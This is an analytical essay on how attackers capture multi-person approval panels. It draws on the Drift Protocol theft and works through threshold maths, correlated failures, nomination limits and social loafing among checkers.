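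Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, gave an early loss figure of $280 million, and most later reports give $285 million. Drift has since published an itemised list totalling $295.7 million. A single entry of $10.4 million in SOL, the blockchain's own currency, accounts for nearly all of the difference from $285 million. According to Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026), the forensic firm Mandiant confirmed that the attackers were linked to North Korea.

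Little happened in the six months of contact that anyone would have thought to report. The people contributors met in person were not North Korean, had convincing professional histories and asked well-informed questions about the product. Drift described the conversations as typical of trading firms. The attackers also spread their effort across several contributors and countries, which suggests a much larger budget than one person with a few contacts would have.

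### What the change of signers did

The change on 27 March helped somewhat by cancelling the approvals the attackers had already collected, but the attackers replaced them within three days.

Accounts differ on whether Drift also lowered its approval threshold when it replaced signers. Rekt's anonymous article *Drift Protocol* says that Drift replaced four of the five signers and lowered the threshold from 3 of 5 to 2 of 5. PIF Research Labs' *The Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) also says that four of the signers were new. The drop in the threshold is less certain. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) says that Drift moved to a 2-of-5 arrangement with no waiting period on 27 March but doesn't give the earlier threshold, while BlockSec treats two approvals as already sufficient on 23 March.

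If Rekt is right, the attackers were one approval short before the change, and Drift then removed the need for that approval. If BlockSec is right, they already had enough approvals on 23 March, and the change delayed them by up to a week.

One signer stayed on through the change. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Drain $285 Million From Drift in 10 Seconds*, citing PIF Research Labs, reports that approvals from this signer and one new signer transferred control to the attackers. The article dates the transfer to five hours before the theft, but BlockSec dates it to moments before. The attackers may therefore have needed to win over just one of the four new signers.

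Suppose one captured signer stays on a five-person panel after rotation, and the attacker has an independent 0.3 chance of capturing each of the four new signers. With a threshold of two, the attacker needs to capture at least one of the four, and its chance is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. With a threshold of three, it needs at least two, and its chance is 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.35.

| Threshold | All five signers are new | One captured signer stays on |
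|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 35% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 76% |

The success rate is illustrative and doesn't come from the Drift case. At this rate, lowering the threshold raises the risk somewhat more than keeping the captured signer does, and doing both makes the attacker nearly five times as likely to succeed. Replacing members one at a time can leave a captured member on the panel through several changes, so it looks less attractive here than it did when nobody was captured at the start.

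### How the attackers recovered in three days

Under the four-stage grooming model, in which capturing a signer takes six months on average, an attacker that began grooming four new signers on 27 March would have about a one in 300,000 chance of capturing at least one by 30 March, three days later. If it had already taken all four through the first three stages by 27 March, its chance would be 23%.

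The most natural explanation is that the attackers already had access to people or devices around the new signers. They had spent months with Drift's contributors, so they would not have had to start from scratch with a new signer who came from that group or trusted someone in it. This is an inference, because Drift has not said whether the attackers had met any of the new signers.

Alternatively, this last deception may have needed no friendship. BlockSec suggests that the change of signers may have helped the attackers. Signers expect administrative requests during a handover, so one more is less likely to look suspicious. If so, the attackers' success rate was temporarily higher just after the panel changed, which none of the rotation models allows for. An organisation could refuse dangerous requests for the first few days of each term, while new approvers learn what a normal request looks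 like.

Compromised devices would also explain the speed. Drift suspects that one contributor copied a malicious code repository and that another installed a malicious test version of an app. Rekt states as fact that the attackers used these contributors' devices to reach the signing process, but The Hacker News reports it only as a possibility. Replacing a person achieves little if the attacker controls the new person's devices.

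The case therefore somewhat supports the warning that early access to the surrounding group can outlast a change of panel. It is much weaker evidence about random draws, because Drift did not draw its signers at random from a large pool. Drift also changed its signers because of a planned change in membership, apparently not to shake off an attacker. A random draw from 60 people, most of whom had never met the fake trading firm, might have gone differently.

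One theft also can't show how often rotation fails. If a change of signers had cancelled the attackers' approvals and the attackers had then given up, Drift might never have known about the attempt. Most attacks that rotation defeats never become public, so a collection of famous thefts would make rotation look worse than it is.

### What Drift changed afterwards

Drift's published plans rely mainly on defences other than rotation. Signers must use devices kept only for signing and check each request outside the main signing software. Drift has also ruled out the stored approvals that the attackers used. Only people who need to know will learn who the signers are. The plans don't include replacing signers on a regular schedule.

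Drift is also adding a waiting period before important changes take effect, with alerts when someone proposes one. Rekt reproduces a comparison showing that two similar projects already had a 12-hour delay and a third had a full day. In the theft, three of the five signers had no chance to object, because two approvals were enough and the change took effect immediately. If each of those three independently had a 50% chance of noticing the request during a waiting period, at least one would notice 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. This protection works however long the attackers have spent building relationships, provided that a signer who notices can stop the change.

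## When does adding approvers stop helping?

An organisation that finds its 3-of-5 panel too risky can add approvers and raise the threshold. If the attacker still holds 12 of the 60 people in the pool, the hypergeometric formula gives a capture probability of 5.0% for a 3-of-5 panel, 2.5% for a 4-of-7 panel and 1.2% for a 5-of-9 panel.

The gain from adding approvers comes from raising the threshold. If the organisation adds members but keeps the threshold at three, the attacker still needs only three votes and has more members to seek them from.

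| Panel | P(capture), majority threshold | P(capture), threshold stays at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 25% |
| 11 | 0.51% | 38% |
| 15 | 0.07% | 63% |

Adding a single member can reduce the risk of capture or the risk of blocking, but not both. With six members and a threshold of four, P(capture) falls to 1.2%, but three people can then block a request, and 8.8% of draws include three or more captured people. With a threshold of three, P(capture) is 8.8% and the risk of blocking is 1.2%. The organisation can reduce both risks only by adding members in pairs.

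### Why majority panels gain from size

Two extra members change the outcome only if the old panel was within one vote. Take a 3-of-5 panel that grows to 4 of 7, and treat each seat as captured independently with probability p. The attacker gains if it had exactly two votes and both newcomers are captured. It loses if it had exactly three and both newcomers are honest. The change in P(capture) is therefore

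10p⁴(1 − p)³ − 10p³(1 − p)⁴ = 10p³(1 − p)³ × (2p − 1).

Adding two approvers lowers the chance that the attacker captures the panel when p is below one half and raises it when p is above one half. The same happens in the pool of 60. With 24 captured people in the pool, the attacker captures a panel of five 31% of the time, a panel of seven 28% and a panel of nine 25%. With 36 captured people, the figures are 69%, 72% and 75%, so larger panels help the attacker.

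This is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem applied to capture. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives the usual statement that if each voter independently picks the right option with a probability above one half, the chance that a majority picks it approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. A captured approver corresponds to a voter who picks the wrong option.

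The newcomers don't have to be as trustworthy as the existing members. If each existing member is captured with probability p and each newcomer with probability r, the same comparison shows that the extra pair helps as long as

r/(1 − r) < √(p/(1 − p)).

When p is 20%, r can be as high as one third, and when p is 5%, the limit is about 19%. The limit doesn't depend on panel size, so it is the same for the sixth and seventh members as for the twentieth and twenty-first. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) cites work by Karotkin and Paroush on cases beyond this limit, where adding much weaker voters makes a committee less accurate and some smaller size is best.

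### A common cause sets a floor

All of this assumes that the attacker wins approvers over separately. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of something that captures all of them at once, such as a forged instruction that no approver would question. P(capture) for a 3-of-5 panel becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0499, or 5.9%. It falls to 3.4% for 4 of 7 and 2.1% for 5 of 9, but adding more approvers can't bring it below 1%.

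The common cause accounts for about a sixth of the risk on the panel of five and almost half on the panel of nine. Once a panel has about 11 members, halving the chance of the common cause reduces the risk more than adding two more members.

Engineers have used this calculation since the 1970s, when the nuclear industry wanted to know how far it could trust backup equipment. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat trace it to a 1974 model in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*. The model splits one unit's total failure rate λ into two parts. A fraction β of failures come from causes that disable all the units together, which gives a common rate of βλ. The rest occur at a rate of (1 − β)λ and disable one unit at a time, and backups protect only against these.

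In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones (2025) says that common-cause failures typically make up one tenth of all failures. Jones concludes that adding more than two or three identical units usually gives little extra reliability if single units rarely fail.

That condition matters for approvers. If units each fail one time in 1,000, a tenth of those failures are shared, and the system fails only when every unit does, then a second unit cuts the risk to just over one in 10,000 and a third hardly changes it. Now suppose the units are approvers on a panel that must be unanimous, and the attacker captures each with probability 20%, with a tenth of captures again shared. The risk is 20% with one approver, 5.3% with two, 2.6% with three and 2.1% with four, against a floor of 2%. A third approver is still worth having because people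 are much less reliable than aircraft parts. Majority panels need even more approvers to get close to the floor.

*How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy* (Harden, 2017), a NASA presentation, calculates how often a spacecraft would lose communication if it had one to eight copies of a line and needed only one to work. Each line fails on one mission in 1,000, a made-up rate, and the shares of failures that hit several lines together are taken from nuclear plants. If two lines failed independently, both would fail on one mission in a million. In Harden's table, both fail on one mission in 14,300, almost always from a common cause.

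Harden reports that each line after the fourth adds less than 1% to reliability, but this measures every gain against the risk with a single line. The later lines look better when measured against the risk that remains. The fifth line removes a third of that risk, and going from four lines to eight cuts the risk from one in 39,700 to one in 233,200. Whether that reduction matters depends on how much harm a failure would do.

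The risk in Harden's table keeps falling because few of the common causes in the nuclear data disable all eight units. The 1974 model has no common causes that disable only some of the units, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues note that it predicts more failures than engineers observe in systems with many backups. A cause that captures every approver is probably rare too, and one that captures most of them, or makes each easier to capture, seems more likely.

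### When the captured share is itself uncertain

A more general model treats the captured share of the pool as unknown. An attacker might win over 5% of the pool with a poor approach and 60% with an excellent one. Whatever the share, which captured people sit on the panel depends only on chance.

In a large panel, random variation in the draw averages out, so the captured share of the panel is close to that of the pool. As the panel grows, P(capture) therefore tends to the probability that the pool's captured share exceeds the threshold, expressed as a fraction of the panel. Romaniega Sancho makes the equivalent point about juries. If all voters have the same unknown competence, the majority of a large jury is reliable only with the probability that this competence is above one half.

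The floor appears only if the approvers share the same uncertainty. If each approver's susceptibility varies separately around 20%, the differences average out and there is no floor. There is also no floor if the attacker's share is uncertain but always below the threshold. For example, if the attacker is equally likely to hold 6 or 18 of the 60 people, P(capture) is 8.0% for a panel of five and 4.1% for a panel of nine, and it keeps falling as the panel grows.

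For a worked case, suppose the share follows the Beta(1,4) distribution. Its mean is 20%, like the 12 people in 60, and the chance that the share exceeds x is (1 − x)⁴. Small shares are the most likely, but the share is above one half with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The exact risk for a panel of n with threshold k has a simple form:

P(capture) = C(n − k + 4, 4) / C(n + 4, 4).

For 3 of 5 this is 15/126, or 11.9%.

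| Majority panel | Exactly 12 of 60 captured | The same, plus a 1% common cause | Share follows Beta(1,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 10.6% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 9.8% |
| 15 | 0.07% | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| 25 | 0 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| Limit | 0 | 1.0% | 6.25% |

The average number of captured people is about the same in every column, but the benefit of a larger panel differs greatly. If the attacker holds exactly 12 people, a panel of 25 is safe, because the attacker needs 13 to capture it. If the share of people the attacker holds is uncertain, the same panel is captured one time in 13.

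Requiring unanimity doesn't solve the problem. If ten approvers must all agree and each is independently captured with probability 20%, the attacker captures the whole panel with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If the captured share of the pool instead follows a Beta(1,4) distribution, which also has a mean of 20%, the probability is 1 in 1,001. Nearly all of those failures happen when the attacker has captured an unusually large share of the pool. In the cases where all ten seats are captured, that share averages 73%.

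Even so, a higher threshold does lower the floor on P(capture). Large panels are captured with probability 6.25% if they need half the votes, 1.2% if they need two thirds and 0.16% if they need four fifths. On a panel of five, moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 cuts P(capture) from 11.9% to 4.0%, lower than any number of extra members could bring it under majority rule. However, two captured members can then block every request, and 28% of draws include at least two.

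### The effective number of approvers

Statisticians summarise this kind of dependence with the correlation ρ between two members' outcomes. It is 0 if the members are independent and 1 if they always fall together. For n members with equal chances of capture, dependence multiplies the variance of the captured share by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel is then as variable as a smaller panel of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

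independent members, which is called the effective number. It can never exceed 1/ρ. In the Beta(1,4) case ρ is 1/6, so five approvers are worth three independent ones, nine are worth 3.9, and no panel is worth more than six.

Nobody has measured this number for approvers under attack. The best measurements come from panels of AI models that grade text, where researchers can compare every vote with a trusted answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, so the last four added only about 0.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

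*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran five small open models with two different prompts each to make ten judges. The correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

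People seem to be less alike. Kohli reports effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on the same kind of question. For a group of nine, those figures would mean correlations of about 0.15 and 0.07. But these correlations describe mistakes on ordinary questions. An attacker looks for a single argument that works on everybody, so the correlation under attack, which is the one that matters for an approver panel, could be much higher.

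The effective number also doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, as Hossain and colleagues warn. In their data, adding weaker open models to the leading ones gave a panel of 11 with an effective number of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models from different companies. The panel of three was still right more often, 93.3% of the time compared with 91.5%. This is partly because its models are individually more accurate, but the pattern of shared errors also matters.

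### Opinion leaders

One common pattern is that several approvers follow the same person. In the opinion-leader model, which Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, each voter copies a leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The leader has no vote. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between two votes is

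ρ = π².

The correlation ρ is the square of the probability that a person copies the leader, because two votes are linked through the leader only if both people copy. A modest correlation can therefore reflect a lot of influence. If ρ is 1/6, each person copies the leader 41% of the time.

Suppose the leader is a respected senior engineer whom the attacker captures with probability 20%, the same as anyone else. If the leader is captured, each approver's chance of voting for the attacker rises to 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2, or 53%. Because that is more than half, a large majority panel will then almost always vote for the attacker, so its overall risk of capture tends to 20% as it grows. The risk is lowest with nine members, at 11.5%, and each extra pair after that raises it slightly.

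The turning point is π = 0.375, or a correlation of about 0.14. Below it, a captured leader can't raise the average approver's chance of voting wrongly above one half, so a large enough panel is safe. Karge's general condition gives the same threshold. The guarantee for large groups holds when π is below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the probability of a right vote minus that of a wrong one, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

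The accompanying guarantee is loose for small panels. With π = 0.1, its upper bound on a five-member panel's failure probability is 51%, while the exact probability is 6.2%.

The table compares three patterns of dependence. In all three, each approver is captured 20% of the time and ρ is 1/6, so the effective numbers are the same.

| Pattern | 3 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Very large majority panel | 10 of 10 |
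|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured share follows Beta(1,4) | 11.9% | 9.8% | 6.25% | 0.10% |
| Everyone falls together 4% of the time, otherwise one in six independently | 7.4% | 4.9% | 4% | 4% |
| Everyone copies a leader 41% of the time | 12.1% | 11.5% | 20% | 0.03% |

Unanimity among ten approvers is 40 times as risky in the second row as in the first. Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski with showing that individual reliability and pairwise correlation alone don't determine how a group will do. So an organisation that measured ρ perfectly would still need to find out what its approvers have in common.

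What ρ does provide is a worst case. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, restate a theorem that Ladha proved in 1992 for majority votes with any pattern of correlation. With a 20% chance of capture per member, it implies that

P(capture) ≤ 1 / (1 + 0.5625 × effective number).

This is 37% for the panel of five and 23% for a very large panel. The opinion leader's 20% is close to that 23%, so the bound is less pessimistic than it may look.

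Influence can also spread from colleague to colleague. Braha and de Aguiar simulate voters who repeatedly copy or oppose the people they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. Correlations were stronger and majorities less accurate in networks where a few people had most of the connections. When people mostly talked to their neighbours, the network kept a larger effective number of independent judgements. In some cases the majority was less accurate after discussion than it would have been if voters had listened only to the leaders. Approvers who record a first vote before consulting anyone would avoid some of this influence, though they may miss a colleague's warning.

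### A stopping rule

Let g be the chance of a common cause that captures everyone, Pₙ the independent risk for a majority panel of n, L the loss from a captured panel, and a the chance that an attacker is at work during a term. Two more members are worth adding as long as

a × L × (1 − g) × (Pₙ − Pₙ₊₂) > cost of two more members, including any delay.

The floor g barely affects the decision to add two more approvers. A high floor makes a panel dangerous, but adding approvers doesn't lower it, so the only benefit is the reduction in independent risk.

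This example assumes that a = 1/5, L = £1 million and g = 1%, and that two more approvers cost £3,000 a term in reading time. The last column leaves out the separate common cause because Beta(1,4) already allows for very large captured shares.

| Enlargement | Value per term, exactly 12 captured | Value per term, share follows Beta(1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | £5,000 | £2,600 |
| 7 to 9 | £2,600 | £1,600 |
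| 9 to 11 | £1,300 | £1,100 |
| 11 to 13 | £600 | £800 |
| 13 to 15 | £260 | £600 |

The organisation should stop at seven members if it is sure that 12 people are captured, and at five if it is unsure what share is captured. At these sizes, the attacker captures the panel of seven 3.4% of the time and the panel of five 11.9% of the time, but enlarging the panel of five is less worthwhile.

With exactly 12 captured, raising the potential loss from £1 million to £10 million moves the stopping point only from seven members to 13, because each added pair of members cuts the independent risk by about half or slightly more. Under Beta(1,4), the gains shrink more slowly, so the rule keeps adding members until there are 21. The attacker would still capture that panel 7.9% of the time, and most organisations would do better to raise the threshold or look for the common cause.

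Delay is less of a problem for majority panels than for unanimous ones. Suppose each approver replies at a constant rate, after one day on average. The third reply out of five then arrives after 0.78 days on average, and the fourth out of seven after 0.76. Waiting for every reply takes an average of 2.3 days with five approvers and 2.9 with ten.

Adding approvers can make decisions worse, though, when total reading time is limited. Arrhenius and Markström compare one person who has all the available time to study a question with three people who each get a third of it. In their simplest case, a person's chance of being right starts at 50% and rises in proportion to the time spent. If one reviewer would reach 80%, three hurried reviewers would reach 60% each, and a majority of them would be right only 65% of the time. The three can do better than the one only if working together makes them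 learn more than twice as fast. One careful reviewer is a poor defence against bribery, but a few people with enough time may be better at catching a well-made false invoice than many without it. Members of a large panel may also read less carefully because they count on one another (see the next section).

### Limits on members from one group

If common causes follow known groupings, such as departments or employers, the organisation can limit how many members come from each. The IETF does this for the committee that chooses its leaders, with the limit of two members per affiliation described earlier. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out the current procedure, in which the chair goes down a randomly ordered list of volunteers until ten seats are full, skipping anyone who would be the third from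 one affiliation. A later update changed who may volunteer but not the limit.

The limit changed who was selected in July 2026. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026), the draw had 168 volunteers. Four of the first ten people drawn were from Huawei, as was the eleventh. The chair kept the first two of these five and continued to the thirteenth name to fill the ten seats. Nothing in the announcement suggests an attempt at capture, and a company with many volunteers will often have several people selected in a random draw.

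The update, *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023), contains the capture calculations mentioned earlier, which assume 300 legitimate volunteers and an attacker who wants six of the ten seats. Without the limit, the attacker needs to add 365 volunteers for a better than even chance. Duke describes this as roughly 60% of the pool, although 365 out of 665 is 55%. With the limit, the attacker needs at least three cooperating organisations, and Duke puts the number of volunteers at 771, or 257 from each.

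The second figure looks too high. The attacker gets six seats if all three organisations have at least two names on the list before the fifth legitimate volunteer. Under the draw the rules describe, this happens half the time with about 573 volunteers and about two thirds of the time with 771. Duke's appendix counts possible committees, but in the actual draw an attacker with many volunteers benefits each time the chair skips a name. The limit still means the attacker needs more than 200 extra people, and it makes capture by one or two organisations impossible.

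Blocking a choice is easier than controlling it. The IETF requires at least seven of the panel's ten voting members to take part in choosing a candidate. Two organisations can hold four of the ten seats between them, and if those four members stay away, only six remain, one fewer than required.

In the running example, suppose the 60 people work in six departments of ten, and the attacker has an approach that captures whole departments. For the table, also suppose that every panel the limit allows is equally likely.

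| Departments captured | No limit | At most two members each | At most one member each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A limit of two approvers per department protects the panel completely against the loss of one department, but very little against the loss of two. A limit of one is much stronger, and it adds little risk if the captured people are spread evenly across departments. With two captured people in each department, it raises P(capture) from 5.0% to 5.8%, because drawing one captured person no longer lowers the chance that the next person drawn is also captured.

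Duke lists three ways an attacker can get round the groups: working with like-minded organisations, paying members of other organisations, and putting forward volunteers with false affiliations. Online attendance lets one person qualify under several names, although qualifying takes at least eight months and a sudden crowd of strangers would attract attention. Under the IETF's rules, a member who changes employer during the term keeps the seat even if the new employer then has more than two members, so a company could hire the members it needs after the draw.

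The limit also has to apply to groups whose members are actually alike. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between AI judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those rates, five judges from one family are worth 1.6 independent ones, and five from different families are worth 2.1. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within one (0.40), while the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. A rule of one judge per company would have missed that division between leading and small models. Similarly, human approvers from five departments may offer little variety if they all report to the same director or trust the same supplier.

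## Can extra approvers make a panel easier to capture?

The calculations so far assume that an approver is as hard to win over on a panel of nine as on a panel of five. But people may check less carefully when they know others are checking too, and an organisation may spend less on protecting each approver when it has more of them. In either case the success rate s rises with panel size, and the rise can outweigh the benefit of a higher threshold.

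### Sagan's argument about guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) made this argument about armed guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. One reason was common causes, since each extra guard is another person who might be helping the attackers. His other two reasons concern how people react to having backup.

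Social shirking means that people take less care because they expect others to make up for it. It can affect guards, who know about one another, but not spare pumps. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces long passages of the article, including Sagan's explanation of why engineers tend to overlook social shirking.

Sagan later gave a nuclear example in *On the Brink*, a book review in The American Scholar. In August 2007, US Air Force staff mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, and its pilots flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana believing they were conventional. Nobody had double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects the same cause in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches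 installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. These cases show that many checkers can miss a fault, but they don't show that fewer checkers would have found it.

Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because a safeguard is in place. Sagan cites research that found child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles in the medicine cabinet.

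Sagan's main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster joint and both failed. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, had warned about the cold the night before. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay, but all four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the second O-ring would seal the joint if the first one failed. The official inquiry instead stressed pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures that had gradually made dangerous launches seem normal. But the managers' own recollections support Sagan's view that the backup reassured them.

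An organisation could make the same mistake with a panel. Moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 7 halves P(capture) in the running example. If the organisation then feels safe enough to let the panel approve payments twice as large, its expected loss returns to its original level, and it must also pay two more approvers for their reading time.

### Bunn's reply

Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone. Each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so in a group of six, each guard is 0% effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody has data on how strong the effect is, and that small changes to the assumption alter the conclusion. One such change would be to assume that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value instead of by 15 points.

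The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective, 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the effectiveness of each of n guards.

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0 | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0 | 85% | 99.8% |
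| 15 | 0 | 70% | 99.9% |

The best number of guards is two under Sagan's assumption and five under the 15% version. Bunn's claim that security never collapses in the 15% version holds only up to the 15 guards shown on his chart. At 30 guards, the same formula gives 18%. His stronger argument is that many sites employ large guard forces, so people with experience guarding those sites evidently don't believe that a handful is the limit.

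Bunn also gives reasons why extra guards might make each guard more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its most sensitive tasks, and it can survive one traitor more easily. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't dare to refuse a senior manager alone may refuse if two colleagues do too.

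In Bunn's view, Sagan's argument shows that organisations need to think carefully about how many guards to use, but doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. Yellman's *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) likewise argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

Bunn also objects that "effectiveness" means little until someone specifies the threat. A force that can defeat three attackers may lose to ten, so US regulators first define the attack a site must withstand and then size its defences to match. Panel designers can do the same by choosing an attacker budget B before they set the panel's size. A panel large enough for an attacker with five attempts may be far too small for one with sixty.

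### A simulation of the three mechanisms

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation and found support for two of the three. The simulated managers keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. When more guards also meant more infiltrators, security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target. Shirking alone wasted guards without making security worse in the long run, though it made the harm from infiltrators worse. Overcompensation alone didn't backfire either, but it led managers to open new risky facilities until they had no safety margin left.

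Whether hiring more guards can make up for shirking depends on how far each guard's effectiveness can fall. In Ghaffarzadegan's model it never falls below 55%, so enough hiring always makes up for the loss, but in Sagan's example it falls to zero and no amount of hiring helps. Even with the 55% limit, a moderate increase in guards reduces their combined strength. Ghaffarzadegan's model puts effectiveness at 100% for ten guards and 70% for twelve, so twelve guards have the strength of 8.4 fully effective ones. It takes more than 17 to match the original ten.

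In the simulation, infiltration became a problem when the number of guards outgrew the managers' capacity to supervise them. Ghaffarzadegan therefore recommends expanding supervisory capacity along with the number of guards.

### Shirking on an approver panel

Suppose that an attacker makes one attempt on each member of a known panel. An attempt on an approver who works alone succeeds 20% of the time, and each colleague added to the panel raises the success rate by two percentage points. (Both figures are illustrative.) The binomial formula then gives:

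| Majority panel | Success rate | P(capture) with shirking | P(capture) if the success rate stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 24% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 28% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 32% | 15.3% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 36% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| 11 | 40% | 24.7% | 1.2% |

The risk falls until the panel has five members and then rises, and a panel of eleven is riskier than a single approver. If each added member raised the success rate by only one percentage point, the risk would be lowest at nine members, at 7.6%.

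Adding approvers makes capture easier when the resulting rise in s outweighs the benefit of the higher threshold. At a success rate of s = 28%, going from 3 of 5 to 4 of 7 would cut P(capture) from 13.8% to 10.2% if nobody became less careful. The larger panel loses this advantage once s reaches 30.9%. The two newcomers therefore reduce P(capture) only if together they raise everyone's s by less than 2.9 points, and in the example they raise it by four.

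Shirking mainly helps an attacker who relies on deception. An approver who barely reads a request is more likely to miss a false invoice, but careless reading doesn't make anyone easier to bribe.

### Experiments on double-checking

Psychologists call the same effect social loafing, and some have measured it in people who check for faults. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system and cross-checked its work while doing other tasks. Some monitored alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Those who shared it and expected only a team result made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the pairs did no better than one person.

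If partners missed failures independently, a 25% drop would cancel the benefit of a second person only if someone working alone found about 89% of failures. At lower detection rates, two people should still beat one. So either the people working alone were very good, or partners tended to miss the same failures.

A drop of that size would make a 3-of-5 panel more likely to approve a false invoice than one approver who knew that nobody else was checking, whatever the original detection rate. Suppose that an approver who works alone spots 60% of false invoices, so s = 0.4. On a panel the same approver spots 45%, so s = 0.55, and the panel approves a false invoice 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the lone approver. If the lone approver spots 90%, the figures are 20% for the panel and 10% for the lone approver.

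The panel does badly here partly because it ignores minority warnings. If any single refusal pauses the request for a closer look, the attacker has to deceive all five approvers, and its chance of success falls from 59% to 5.0%.

Expecting individual feedback prevented the loss. Participants who shared the monitoring but expected this feedback found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. An earlier paper, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people cross-checked less in pairs, and that expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

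Approvers often work in sequence, and then it matters whether they see each other's conclusions. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E hidden in visual noise. In one experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Neither inspector saw the other's results. People in teams searched as long and as thoroughly as those working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. This is slightly more than the 65% expected if both members of a pair searched as well as someone working alone and missed targets independently.

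In another experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought the first had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between the first and second inspectors was statistically significant. For the last quarter of the images, Cymek removed the marks, as if the first inspector had become tired and started missing everything. The second inspectors still found 34% of the targets, about the same as the 36% that people working alone found.

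This is mildly encouraging for approvers who can see that a colleague has already approved a request. However, these participants had only one task. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which people had other work to do at the same time, and second inspectors cut their effort substantially only when they could see a reliable partner's decisions. Approvers who fit requests in between other duties are closer to that situation.

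All of these participants also knew that researchers were observing them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* covers a related study in which people checked a robot's work, and quotes the researchers as saying that motivation drops much more in long, routine shifts with little feedback. The laboratory figures may therefore understate the loss in an office. None of the experiments tested panels of five or had anyone try to persuade the participants, whose task was to find faults.

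### Dividing a fixed protection budget

A larger panel can be weaker even if everyone stays careful. An organisation protects its approvers with training, secure devices and the security team's attention, and if it has a fixed amount of these, adding approvers leaves less for each one. Bunn reports some evidence of this at US nuclear plants after 2001, where the push for more guards had led to tired staff, weaker background checks and shorter training.

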